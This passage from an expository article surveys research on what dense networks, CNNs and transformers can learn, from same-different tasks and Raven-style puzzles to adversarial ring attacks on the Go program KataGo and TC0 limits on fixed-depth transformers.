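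With only one symbol in the input, attention has no other symbol to compare it with. The model has to learn a table of weights that turns the vector for D into an output that favours D. Training on A, B and C mainly changes what this table does to vectors that point in similar directions to theirs. In a wide embedding, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so these changes barely affect D.

Adding a second number, b, to each head fixes this. The head passes on b times the original vector along with its usual output. If training on A, B and C increases b, copying improves for D as well. Boix-Adserà and colleagues added both repairs to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. This added 288 numbers to a model with 117 million weights. When they trained it from scratch on Wikipedia text, the repairs lowered perplexity from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger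 one. Lower perplexity means better predictions. These gains are modest, and predicting Wikipedia text isn't mainly a test of reasoning.

*To See the Unseen* (2026) reports that the repairs run into problems when an input contains several unseen symbols. In its experiments, the vectors that represent unseen tokens as inputs and as possible outputs tended to collapse together. This happens naturally when a model is trained to predict the next token, because training keeps lowering the scores of tokens that never occur, which pushes their output vectors in similar directions. A head that passes vectors on unchanged can't help much if the vectors for C and D are nearly the same.

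*To See the Unseen* proposes ways to counter the collapse and reports some signs of it in Google's Gemma 3 models, which were considerably slower to fine-tune on unseen tokens. Most of its experiments used small models and problems in propositional logic. The problem is less common in ordinary use because language models split an unfamiliar word into smaller tokens they have usually seen before.

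### Dense networks with the same training budget

In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024, revised 2025), William Tong and Cengiz Pehlevan of Harvard challenged the idea that dense networks are poor at relations. They gave dense networks, transformers and a simplified MLP-Mixer the same total training computation. The MLP-Mixer alternates between mixing information across positions and within each position. It has no attention, but it reuses weights in a way that an ordinary dense network does not.

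The first tests required in-context learning, working out a new task from examples in the input while the weights stay fixed. In the regression test, each input contained several pairs (x, y) that followed a hidden linear rule, plus one x whose y was missing, and the rule changed from one input to the next. With eight example pairs and enough computation, all three kinds of network came close to the lowest possible error. Transformers were slightly better with little computation.

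When the input contained more than 26 example pairs, the dense network failed to learn in context, and its error approached that of always guessing zero. The Mixer remained close to the optimum. The dense network likely failed because it has separate weights for every position, so each extra pair gives it more to learn.

The classification test showed no such breakdown. The network saw eight labelled points and had to label another point from one of the same clusters. All three kinds of network reached almost zero error with enough computation, and dense networks did slightly better when computation was limited. As the training data became more varied, all three switched from memorising it to using the examples in the input. In both tests, transformers switched with somewhat less varied data than dense networks did.

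Dense networks did best on three tasks adapted from psychology experiments on people and animals:

| Task | What the network must find | Result with equal computation | Result under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to sample | Which of five points on a circle is closest to a sixth point | Dense network clearly ahead | Dense network coped with circles of other sizes, transformer did not |
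| Sphere oddball | Which of six points has been moved away from a cluster | Dense network clearly ahead | Dense network stayed perfect at greater distances, transformer got worse |
| Line oddball | Which of six points lies off a line | Dense network slightly ahead | Dense network ahead in almost every test |

On the match-to-sample task, no network from either family did well on points in scrambled order when the training data had always listed the five points in clockwise order. The order doesn't affect which point is closest, so the dense network's success on circles of other sizes did not show that it had learned the fully general rule.

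Tong and Pehlevan also built a network that received only dot products between the points, a hand-picked measure of their relations. This measure suited the first two tasks, on which the network was the most efficient, but not the line task, which it could not learn until they added more layers.

The comparison has limits. On the psychology tasks, the transformers had at most four layers, one attention head per layer and 32 numbers per position. All the networks received an endless supply of new examples, which Tong and Pehlevan acknowledge favours dense networks. The form of the input can also affect the results. In a simpler test, where the linear rule never changed, transformers did much worse than dense networks when each of the 64 input numbers was a separate token. Grouping the numbers into larger tokens steadily closed the gap.

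The inputs on the psychology tasks were coordinates, so every input unit was active during training. Marcus had already accepted that a network can learn a general rule with a similar encoding. The tasks show that dense networks can learn relations between quantities, but they do not test whether a network can handle a symbol with its own input unit that was never active in training.

### Whether the two papers conflict

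In an appendix, Tong and Pehlevan challenge the theorem directly with the same-different task. Their network, which had four hidden layers of 256 units, trained on half of the available symbols and was then tested on pairs made from the other half. It did substantially better than chance once there were more than about 512 symbols in total, and was almost perfect above about 4,096. Tong and Pehlevan present this as success on a task that the theorem had made "ostensibly impossible".

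However, they had changed the input by replacing each symbol with its vector from a table of random vectors, using the same table for both positions. As in a transformer, exchanging C and D in the table turns CC into DD instead of CD, so the proof no longer applies. Tong and Pehlevan make this point themselves and call the original one-hot scheme "pathological". The two results are compatible because they concern different networks.

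The network now succeeds because every position uses the same embedding table. Turning symbols into vectors would not have been enough, because the first layer of a dense network with one-hot inputs already does that. It assigns each symbol a random vector, but the vector for C in the first position is unrelated to the vector for C in the second. If Tong and Pehlevan had used a separate embedding table for each position, swapping C and D in the second table alone would have restored the symmetry, and the network would have failed again.

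A shared table is a form of weight sharing, equivalent to a convolution with a filter of size 1, so the successful network was not strictly dense all the way from the symbols to the answer. But the table is a small, conventional addition and contains no attention. Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave their transformer a shared table and their dense network none, so their comparison does not show that attention is necessary for recognising sameness. Their theorem still holds for a network with separate inputs for every symbol and position, and no amount of extra data will fix such a network.

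Tong and Pehlevan also give a general condition for success. A network's error on unseen inputs must be small if the network fits its training data, if its output and the correct answer both change smoothly, and if every unseen input is close to a seen one. This is true but hardly explains their experiment, because a few thousand random vectors leave a space of 256 dimensions almost entirely empty, so most unseen pairs are far from every training pair.

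### How a dense network can recognise sameness

A follow-up provides a better explanation. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, construct a solution with only four hidden units. Let z and z′ be the vectors for the two symbols, and let S(z) be the sum of the numbers in z. The network computes:

f(z, z′) = | S(z) + S(z′) | − r | S(z) − S(z′) |

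Two hidden units compute each absolute value, and r is a positive weight. A positive output means "same". If the symbols are the same, the second term is zero and the output is positive. If they differ, the second term is usually large enough to make the output negative. For random vectors, the probability of correctly answering "different" is (2/π) arctan r, which is 50% when r is 1, about 94% when r is 10 and over 99% when r is 100. The formula doesn't depend on any particular symbol, so it works equally well on new ones.

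Whether training finds a solution like this depends on how much the hidden layer changes. In "rich" training, the hidden weights move far from their starting values. Networks trained this way learned the task from relatively few symbols, and the length of the vectors made little difference. In "lazy" training, the hidden features barely change, and the network mostly learns how to combine them. It can still succeed, but the number of symbols it needs may grow with the square of the vector length. The same pattern appeared in same-different tests on images. Two dense networks with the same layers can therefore need very different amounts of data because of their training settings.

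Dense networks have also managed a harder version of the task. The network receives two pairs of symbols and must decide whether they show the same relation. AA matches BB, for example, but not BC. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not succeeded, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). It cites a 2023 study in which Atticus Geiger and colleagues found that networks trained by ordinary back-propagation could generalise on such tasks, provided that each symbol had a distributed representation, a pattern across many shared inputs instead of one input of its own.

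In all these same-different tasks, the network only has to choose between two familiar answers, but Marcus's identity function requires a new output for every new input. A shared table at the input doesn't solve that problem if each possible answer still has its own output unit, because the weights for a new answer's unit were never trained to produce that answer.

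## Convolutional networks on sameness and on Go

A shape that a network has never seen still consists of pixels that were active in training, so the theorem about unseen symbols doesn't cover pictures. Even so, convolutional networks had great trouble judging whether two shapes in a picture were the same. Researchers also suspected that convolution was the reason an amateur could beat a Go program that normally outplays every professional. Later experiments changed the training for the shape task and the architecture for Go, and their results give a fair idea of how much convolution contributed to each failure.

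### The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test

François Fleuret and colleagues introduced the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT) in 2011. Each of its 23 problems has two classes of pictures that show simple closed outlines in black on white. The solver sees examples of both classes and has to find the rule that separates them. In problem 1, the two outlines match in one class and differ in the other. In problem 9, the largest of three outlines lies between the other two in only one of the classes.

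Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, tried CNNs on all 23 problems. For each problem they generated a million training pictures and a million test pictures. They trained nine networks with two, four or six convolutional layers, each with one of three filter sizes. Every network had three dense layers of 1,024 units on top. They reported the best result.

The networks learned many of the problems about position or contact well. They did worse on every problem about sameness, and on some of these, such as problem 20, the best network did hardly better than chance. Problem 20 requires telling whether one outline is the mirror image of the other, reflected in the line midway between them. People in the 2011 study needed about six examples on average to learn this rule.

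The choice of network made little difference on the spatial problems, where the best and worst of the nine networks were less than 10 percentage points apart. Deeper networks did clearly better on sameness, an early sign that the networks had difficulty partly because they were small, even for 2018.

### Two questions about the same pictures

The SVRT problems differ in their pictures as well as their rules, so a low score on sameness might come from the pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore made a new set of pictures to use for two tasks. Each picture contained at least two small square patterns of random pixels on a blank background. One network had to classify the pictures by whether any two patterns were identical, and another by whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other.

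Each network trained on 20 million freshly generated pictures, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times. On the spatial question, every run approached 100% accuracy almost at once. On sameness, accuracy stayed at 50% until it suddenly jumped, but in some runs it never did. When the picture was more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the runs stayed at 50%. Networks with twice as many convolutional layers, or with wider layers, failed to learn in more runs but reached higher accuracy when they did learn.

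Larger patterns, on the other hand, caused no extra difficulty. Going from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 pixels raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to about 563 trillion, so the networks can't have been memorising patterns. Kim and colleagues suggest that they learned subtraction templates instead. A template of this kind computes:

t = Σ w(d) x(p + d) − Σ w(d) x(p + s + d), summed over the offsets d within a pattern

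Here x is the picture, w is a set of weights, p is the position of one pattern and s is the separation between the two patterns. If the patterns are identical, the sums cancel and t is zero, whatever the patterns look like. Convolution can reuse the template wherever the pair lies, but each separation needs its own template. Two 4 by 4 patterns can have about 1,400 separations in a picture 30 pixels wide and about 62,000 in one 180 pixels wide. This would explain why larger pictures were so much harder, although Kim and colleagues call it a working hypothesis and did not look for the templates inside the networks.

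To check the idea, Kim and colleagues split each picture by hand into two, each with one pattern in its original place. The same convolutional layers processed the two pictures separately, and dense layers compared the results. This network learned sameness within 5 million examples at every picture size. Convolution could evidently extract the information needed for the comparison once the objects had been separated. Kim and colleagues think that brains separate objects through attention, working memory and perceptual grouping, all of which rely on feedback that an ordinary CNN lacks.

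They also tested a relation network, which takes the features that a CNN computes at each location and compares every pair of locations. It struggled with large pictures too. In another test, they trained it on pairs of simple coloured shapes, leaving out one combination of colour and shape, such as the cyan square. It reached about 90% on the training pictures but stayed at chance on pairs that included the missing combination, even though it had seen cyan circles and green squares. But it had only 11 combinations to learn from. The dense networks of Tong and Pehlevan needed hundreds of different symbols before they recognised sameness in new ones, so a failure with 11 is weak evidence about the architecture.

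Kim and colleagues concluded that feedforward networks have a "fundamental inability to efficiently and robustly learn visual relations". Their results support the word "efficiently" but not "fundamental", because they trained only fairly small networks, from random weights and on one narrow task at a time.

### The same networks after pretraining

If the template explanation is right, transformers should do better, since self-attention doesn't need a separate template for each distance. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023, revised 2025), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer of the kind Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced. They used four kinds of object: squiggles like the outlines in the SVRT, handwritten characters, textured coloured shapes, and photographs of everyday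 things. Each training set had 6,400 pictures, each showing two objects, and the test pictures showed only objects that weren't in the training set.

When trained from scratch on squiggles, ResNet-50 scored 49.8% on new squiggles. ViT-B/16 scored 51.7%, so its self-attention did not help. Both networks had fitted their training pictures almost perfectly, so they had memorised them.

The researchers then started from networks pretrained with CLIP, an OpenAI method that uses 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP adjusts an image network and a text network together until the vector for each picture points in nearly the same direction as the vector for its caption. The researchers trained the image networks further, or fine-tuned them, on the same 6,400 pictures. ResNet-50 then scored 97.7% on new squiggles and ViT-B/16 scored 99.6%. On the three other kinds of object, which were not used in fine-tuning,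 ResNet-50 averaged 83.9% and ViT-B/16 averaged 97.8%.

| Objects in the training pictures | ResNet-50 from scratch, new objects of the same kind | ViT-B/16 from scratch, new objects of the same kind | ResNet-50 after CLIP, the three other kinds | ViT-B/16 after CLIP, the three other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 49.8% | 51.7% | 83.9% | 97.8% |
| Handwritten characters | 69.2% | 54.8% | 88.9% | 82.0% |
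| Textured shapes | 82.6% | 92.9% | 76.7% | 68.5% |
| Photographs | 80.2% | 76.7% | 67.6% | 72.6% |

ResNet-50 had the same layers in both experiments, so its rise from chance to 97.7% on squiggles must have come from the weights it started with. Convolution therefore did not prevent it from learning sameness. The kind of pretraining mattered a great deal. Networks pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs also learned to handle new squiggles, but on other kinds of object ResNet-50 averaged only 58.3% and the transformer 59.3%. CLIP pretraining may have worked better because CLIP's collection is much larger and more varied than ImageNet, or because its captions may contain phrases such as "two of", which could teach a network something about sameness directly. Tartaglini and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

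The transformer's 14-point lead after training on squiggles is not strong evidence for its architecture, because the lead depends on the training objects. ResNet-50 was ahead after training on handwritten characters or textured shapes. Averaged over all four rows, the two networks are almost level after CLIP pretraining, at 79.3% and 80.2%.

Some of the errors also came from a badly placed cutoff between "same" and "different". A measure that avoids this problem is how often the network gives a random "same" picture a higher sameness score than a random "different" one. By this measure, the transformer trained on squiggles scored almost 100% on other kinds of object, and the ResNet-50 trained on squiggles scored about 91%. ResNet-50 did better than the transformer when they were trained on textured shapes (90% against 84%) or photographs (92% against 85%).

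The transformers did have a clear advantage on Tartaglini and colleagues' realistic pictures of solid objects on a table, in which the objects were rotated and lit so that no two copies matched pixel by pixel. Transformers pretrained with CLIP scored 80 to 90% on these without further training, while none of the ResNets did so consistently. ViT-B/16 is larger than the ResNet, with 86 million weights against 23 million, but size doesn't seem to be the whole reason. A newer CNN with 89 million weights scored 87.0% on new squiggles after ImageNet pretraining, compared with 95.4% for ViT-B/16. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the difference to self-attention, which can compare distant parts of a picture in the first layer.

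When the two handwritten characters in each "different" pair were mirror images, even the best transformer classified nearly all of these pairs as the same, so its accuracy fell from 97.7% to 51.6%. Training software often flips images at random to get more examples from them, so the network may have learned to ignore mirroring in pretraining.

### Training a network to generalise

Four hundred million pictures is a lot of pretraining data for such a simple relation. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) went back to the small networks of Kim and colleagues and changed only the training procedure. Their pictures came from problem 1 of the SVRT and nine variations that Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers designed in 2022, which use different kinds of shape such as arrows, polygons and scrambled outlines.

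Under ordinary training on all ten kinds, the networks mostly stayed at chance. The main exception was the two-layer network, which reached 99% on the scrambled shapes and 80% on a set made of straight lines. Gupta and colleagues then used meta-learning, which trains a network to learn quickly from a few examples. The two methods minimise different quantities:

Ordinary training: Σ Lₜ(θ), summed over the kinds of shape t

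Meta-learning: Σ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)), summed over the kinds of shape t

Here θ stands for the network's weights, Lₜ is the loss on shapes of kind t, ∇Lₜ is its gradient and α is the step size, 0.01. Meta-learning trains the weights to work well after one more step of gradient descent, rather than as they are, which is the aim of ordinary training. In each round, a copy of the network took that step using 4 to 10 labelled practice pictures. The software then measured the copy's errors on three other pictures of the same kind and adjusted the original weights to reduce them. A detail such as the angle of one corner rarely helps with the other three pictures, so this method favours features that many pictures have in common.

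The network with six convolutional layers became almost perfect on all ten kinds of shape, while the two-layer network still failed on most of them. Gupta and colleagues then left each kind out of training in turn and tested the six-layer network on it. The network scored about 95% or more on seven of the ten kinds and did worse on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. Lines were the hardest, but it still scored above chance on them, whereas much larger ResNets had scored at chance in the 2022 study.

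Both training methods used the same pictures, roughly 100,000 by the numbers given, or about a tenth of what Kim and colleagues had used for a single problem. The comparison favours meta-learning in one respect, because the network could take one step of gradient descent on ten labelled pictures of the new kind before its test. But that step can't teach a network sameness from nothing when full ordinary training has failed, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights.

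### Raven-style puzzles

Sameness is only one relation. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test, the solver has to infer the rule behind a grid of figures and fill in the missing one. *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* (Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky, 2025) uses a simplified version, in which the solver sees a row of three panels and decides which of two other rows follows the same rule. Each rule applies a relation to an attribute. In "constant shape", for example, all the objects have the same shape, while their size, shade and number may vary.

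Shang and colleagues trained each network to classify rows by 35 of 40 rules and tested it on the other five. The network turned every row into a vector, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if the sample's vector was closer to the matching row's vector than to the other row's. The five test rules used relations that had appeared in training, so the test was whether the network could apply a relation to another attribute, for example by going from "constant number" to "constant shape".

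They compared four networks, all trained from scratch:

| Network | How it relates the panels | Rank on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL) | Convolutional layers, then one small relational module that it reuses across attributes | 1 |
| Vision transformer | Self-attention among 27 patches, nine from each panel | 2 |
| Wild Relation Network | Compares panels in pairs and combines the results | 3 |
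| ResNet-50 | Convolution over all three panels at once | 4 |

All four models did better than chance, and the two lowest scores were close. ResNet-50 learned the arithmetic rules it was trained on, such as adding the numbers in two panels to get the third, but transferred them poorly to new attributes. The vision transformer did better than the plain CNN, as one would expect if comparing distant parts of a picture helps. But the best model also begins with convolutional layers, and it beat the transformer because its designers added a relational module that applies the same weights to each attribute.

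On a set of 130 questions, SCL made errors 26.8% of the time, compared with 27.0% for 25 people recruited online. SCL and the people tended to fail on the same pairs of rules, and the people took longer on the pairs where SCL made more errors. These results don't show that SCL is as general as a person, because it had trained on 350,000 rows from this one kind of puzzle, while the people had only written instructions and three practice questions.

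*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) takes this approach further. Its network represents each object as a list of bits, and small lookup tables are wired to compare each bit of one object with the same bit of another. Two identical objects agree on every bit, so the pattern of agreement is familiar even when the objects are new. Accuracy fell only slightly when there were very few training objects, while the transformer-based networks in the comparison needed rich training data to learn the rules. The drawback of this less flexible design is that the network has difficulty expressing and combining several relations at once.

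### Convolution and search in Go

Go, by contrast, is where convolutional networks had their most famous success outside image recognition. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one.

Convolution suits Go because the board resembles a small picture and many local patterns of stones mean much the same wherever they occur. DeepMind's AlphaGo combines convolutional networks with a search through possible moves. The networks pick out promising moves and estimate who is likely to win from a given position. The search tries those moves and possible replies, applies the networks to the resulting positions, and gradually concentrates on the lines that look best. The program usually plays better when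 it searches more.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one, as *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* recounts. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates superhuman play to another AlphaGo win, in May 2017. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself, and the same method worked for chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

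These programs show that convolutional networks can contribute to long-range planning, so they are useful for more than vision. But the networks relied on search to keep track of the sequences of moves, so AlphaGo's record was achieved by the whole system, not by the network alone.

### The ring that KataGo misjudged

KataGo is the strongest Go program with openly available code, and it works much like AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, but it was otherwise a poor player. According to *Human games*, a page about the project, a novice on the research team beat the adversary convincingly.

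The adversary leaves a small group of its own stones for KataGo to surround. KataGo's stones then form a ring, which the adversary surrounds from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. People can learn the method, and *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes how Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, beat KataGo. The long version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, reports that the adversary could still win when KataGo searched more, using up to 10 million steps per move.

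David Wu, who created KataGo, explained in an online discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* why convolution might be responsible. Each 3 by 3 layer reaches only neighbouring points, so a natural way to count the liberties of a long chain of stones is to pass totals along it. If the total arriving from the east is three and the current stone adds one liberty, the total passed to the west is four. This method works as long as the chain has ends rather than forming a loop.

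In a ring, the message comes back to where it started. If a ring of 20 stones has three liberties, the message has counted three after one lap and six after two, so the group looks safer than it is. A correct method would have to track which stones the message had already passed, and that is harder to learn. The problem is similar to the one in the connectedness theorem in *Perceptrons*, but no such theorem applies here, because nine 3 by 3 layers are enough for a unit at the centre to depend on the whole board.

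Wu had some evidence for this account. Editing a position to break the ring removes KataGo's misjudgement, even when the inner group is still surrounded. Small rings around a single point don't cause the error. Wu also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training did little to push the network toward a better method. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution together with scarce data was the main cause, but had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

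The same weakness turned up in other strong programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. They also used convolutional networks and learned by playing against themselves, so either the architecture or the training could explain it. One participant in the discussion argued that both could contribute, because a network that can't recognise rings in general might learn to avoid them in one corner, then lose to rings in another corner, and forget the first lesson while learning the second.

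### A transformer in place of the CNN

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the explanation by building a Go program around a vision transformer. Nobody had trained a strong one before, so they trained a 16-layer network using only games it played against itself. It was weaker than a CNN with the same amount of search. With 32,768 search steps per move, it played at what they judged to be the level of the best human players, and it won two of three games against professionals.

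The transformer had the same weakness. After further training against it, the adversary won 78% of games, even though the transformer used 65,536 search steps per move. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 steps. That adversary loses to human amateurs, so it should not have won any. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards.

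Tseng and colleagues also tried to repair KataGo without changing its architecture. Its developers had begun to start some practice games from positions with rings, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. The researchers tested the resulting versions. They also put an older version through nine rounds of training, in which KataGo learned to beat the current adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. They trained fresh attacks against each program:

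| Program | What had changed | Search steps per move | Games lost to the ring attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Nothing | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Some practice games began with rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | More such practice, including newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated training against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

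The attackers trained for different lengths of time and the programs differ in strength, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. But none of the changes removed the weakness. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against, usually in more than 95% of games, but it could still lose to a slightly different ring. People find these variations equally easy to deal with. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

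The December 2023 version of KataGo also lost 91% of games to an attack that involved no ring, although the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more. The adversary got KataGo to give away two stones when the rule against repeating a position prevented it from recapturing. KataGo's network receives the moves forbidden by this rule as part of its input, so missing information from a distant part of the board did not cause the failure.

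Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, and suspect that self-play does. When a program trains against a copy of itself, both players fail to recognise that a ring is vulnerable. Neither tries to attack one, so the games contain almost nothing that would correct the mistake. This is plausible, but they did not test whether another training method would remove the weakness. They name some candidates, such as training against a varied population of opponents.

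### How far convolution was to blame

The transformer experiment shows that a Go program can have this weakness without convolution, but convolution may still have contributed to KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem. They also cite a study from the same year in which a network combining convolution and self-attention handled ring positions better than a CNN of similar size, though it still made mistakes. Wu's message-passing account of how KataGo miscounts could still be right, because a transformer trained on the same kind of games may have learned a different shortcut that fails on the same positions.

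The evidence against a ceiling is more direct for sameness, because CNNs eventually learned the relation. Kim and colleagues found a real failure of small networks under ordinary training, which Gupta and colleagues reproduced and then eliminated. The remaining difference is in how much training data the networks need. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that infants need fewer than ten examples to generalise sameness to new objects, while both their networks needed thousands on top of a huge pretraining set. Self-attention reduces the amount needed in some tests and a purpose-built relational module reduces it in others, but an ordinary transformer trained from scratch on squiggles did no better than the CNN.

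Neither failure comes with a proof like the one for dense networks and unseen symbols. In the experiments on sameness, changing the training data or the training objective was enough to overcome the failure. Nobody has shown that convolutional networks can't learn to judge rings in Go, however much they are trained, but the defenses that Tseng and colleagues tested worked much better against known attacks than against new ones. KataGo's record shows that good average results on familiar positions are weak evidence that a network has learned the general rule.

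## What a fixed number of layers can compute

The strongest theoretical limit on transformers concerns inputs that get longer while the number of layers stays the same. It comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or hardware needed to solve them. The limit holds for every setting of the weights, so no training method can get around it. But it applies only to problems whose inputs can be arbitrarily long, and for the most interesting examples it depends on an unproven conjecture.

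### Circuits of fixed depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that turns a list of zeros and ones into an answer. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes when hardware is unlimited. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem at every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length.

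TC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve with threshold gates when its depth is the same at every length and its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. Parity is in TC0 because the counting network described earlier has one layer of hidden units and one output unit, whether the list has 20 digits or 20,000. Adding up a long list of numbers, multiplying, dividing and sorting are also in TC0.

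According to the encyclopedia article *TC (complexity)*, theorists in 1988 proposed the family of complexity classes that includes TC0 to formalise what artificial neural networks can compute.

### From a transformer to a circuit

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0. The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a threshold circuit. An attention score is a sum of products, and a head's output is a sum over all positions followed by a division. Threshold circuits can compute all of this at a fixed depth, however many positions there are.

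If one layer needs a circuit 50 gates deep, for example, a model with 96 layers, such as GPT-3, needs one 4,800 gates deep. A longer input makes the circuit wider, since every pair of positions needs a score, but the depth is the same for a hundred tokens as for a million.

The theorem lets each number inside the network use a multiple of log n bits, where n is the number of tokens. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. Merrill and Sabharwal consider this realistic, since practical models use 16 or 32 bits, and it is enough for a number to identify any position in the input. Earlier proofs that transformers can imitate any computer assumed unlimited precision, which allows one number to store the whole input. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) showed that the limit still holds at much higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

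Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem also requires the transformer to answer in a single pass, and they point out that it doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. The theorem concerns exact answers at every input length, so a transformer may still solve a hard problem perfectly on short inputs.

Which problems the theorem rules out depends on how the circuits for different input lengths are related. If they can be unrelated, a family of circuits can solve even some problems that no computer program can. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore proved that a single program using very little memory can generate all the circuits for a given transformer. Theorists call such a family uniform. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) tightened this requirement.

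Merrill and Sabharwal list several problems that transformers of this kind can't solve for all input lengths. Most of these results depend on an unproved assumption. For satisfiability, which asks whether a logical formula can be made true, the assumption is that uniform TC0 differs from NP.

Planning in its general form is provably out of reach without any such assumption. A computer can solve any problem in uniform TC0 with memory proportional to log n, whereas general planning is as hard as any problem that takes polynomial memory, and theorists proved in the 1960s that the larger amount of memory solves more problems. The permanent, a relative of the determinant with no minus signs, is also provably out of reach under the tighter version of the theorem. But most complexity theorists think no efficient program can solve either problem, so these examples don't put transformers at a disadvantage.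 A problem that a patient person finds easy would be a more telling example.

### Parity under different assumptions

Parity looked like such an example. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020), Michael Hahn proved two results about it. The first, which doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture, concerns hard attention, in which each head copies the value from the position with the highest score instead of averaging. For any such transformer and a long enough list, one can fix a small share of the digits so that the output depends on only a limited number of the others. Parity depends on every digit, so the transformer must get some lists wrong.

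Hahn's second, weaker result concerns ordinary soft attention. If the scores stay within a fixed range, no position in a list of n digits can receive more than C/n of a head's attention, for some constant C. Flipping one digit then changes the average by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, and the same holds after any fixed number of layers. A flip in a list of 4,000 digits can therefore change the final output only about a tenth as much as in a list of 400. Since the flip reverses the correct answer, the network's confidence falls as lists get longer.

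A transformer can give correct answers even when its confidence is low. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed weights that let a soft-attention transformer compute parity for inputs of any length. They kept its confidence high by using layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each vector. Their construction is consistent with Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, because parity is in TC0.

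Ordinary transformers can represent parity, but training rarely finds weights that compute it for long lists. Hahn and Mark Rofin offered an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024). When a transformer's output depends strongly on every digit, small changes to its weights spoil the answer on long inputs. Such solutions are isolated, and training tends to settle on functions that depend less on each digit.

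### Five cups

A better candidate is tracking objects as they change places. Take five cups labelled A to E in a row, with a list of swaps to carry out:

| Swap these positions | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 4 and 5 | B C A E D |
| 1 and 5 | D C A E B |

Counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough, because the order of the swaps matters. Doing the second swap first would give C A B D E instead of B C A D E.

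But combining swaps is faster than working through the list one at a time. The first two swaps together amount to the rule "take the cups from positions 2, 3, 1, 4, 5", and the last two amount to "take the cups from positions 4, 2, 3, 5, 1". Applying the second rule to B C A D E gives D C A E B, as before. Enough hardware can combine all the neighbouring pairs at once, so a list of 1,024 swaps shrinks to 512 rules, then 256, and reaches a single rule after ten rounds, while a million swaps take 20 rounds.

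This puts the problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by log-depth circuits of two-input gates, meaning circuits with depth proportional to log n. NC1 contains all of TC0, because such a circuit can compute the same function as one large threshold gate.

In the 1980s David Barrington proved that five cups are as hard as anything in NC1. The proof turns logic into movements. Let x and y be two conditions, and p and q two ways of rearranging the cups. Now carry out p if x is true, q if y is true, undo p if x is true, and undo q if y is true. If either condition is false, everything cancels and the cups return to where they were. If both are true, they end up somewhere else, provided p and q are chosen well. One suitable choice is:

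p moves cups 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1

q moves cups 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1

p, q, undo p, undo q moves cups 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1

The arrangement of the cups now shows whether "x and y" is true. The result is again a cycle through all five positions, so it can serve as p or q in the next step. Each further level of gates multiplies the number of movements by four, so a circuit of depth d becomes a list of about 4ᵈ movements. If d is log₂ n, the list has only about n² movements. With four cups or fewer, repeating this step eventually produces a rule that moves nothing, and tracking the cups is known to be in TC0.

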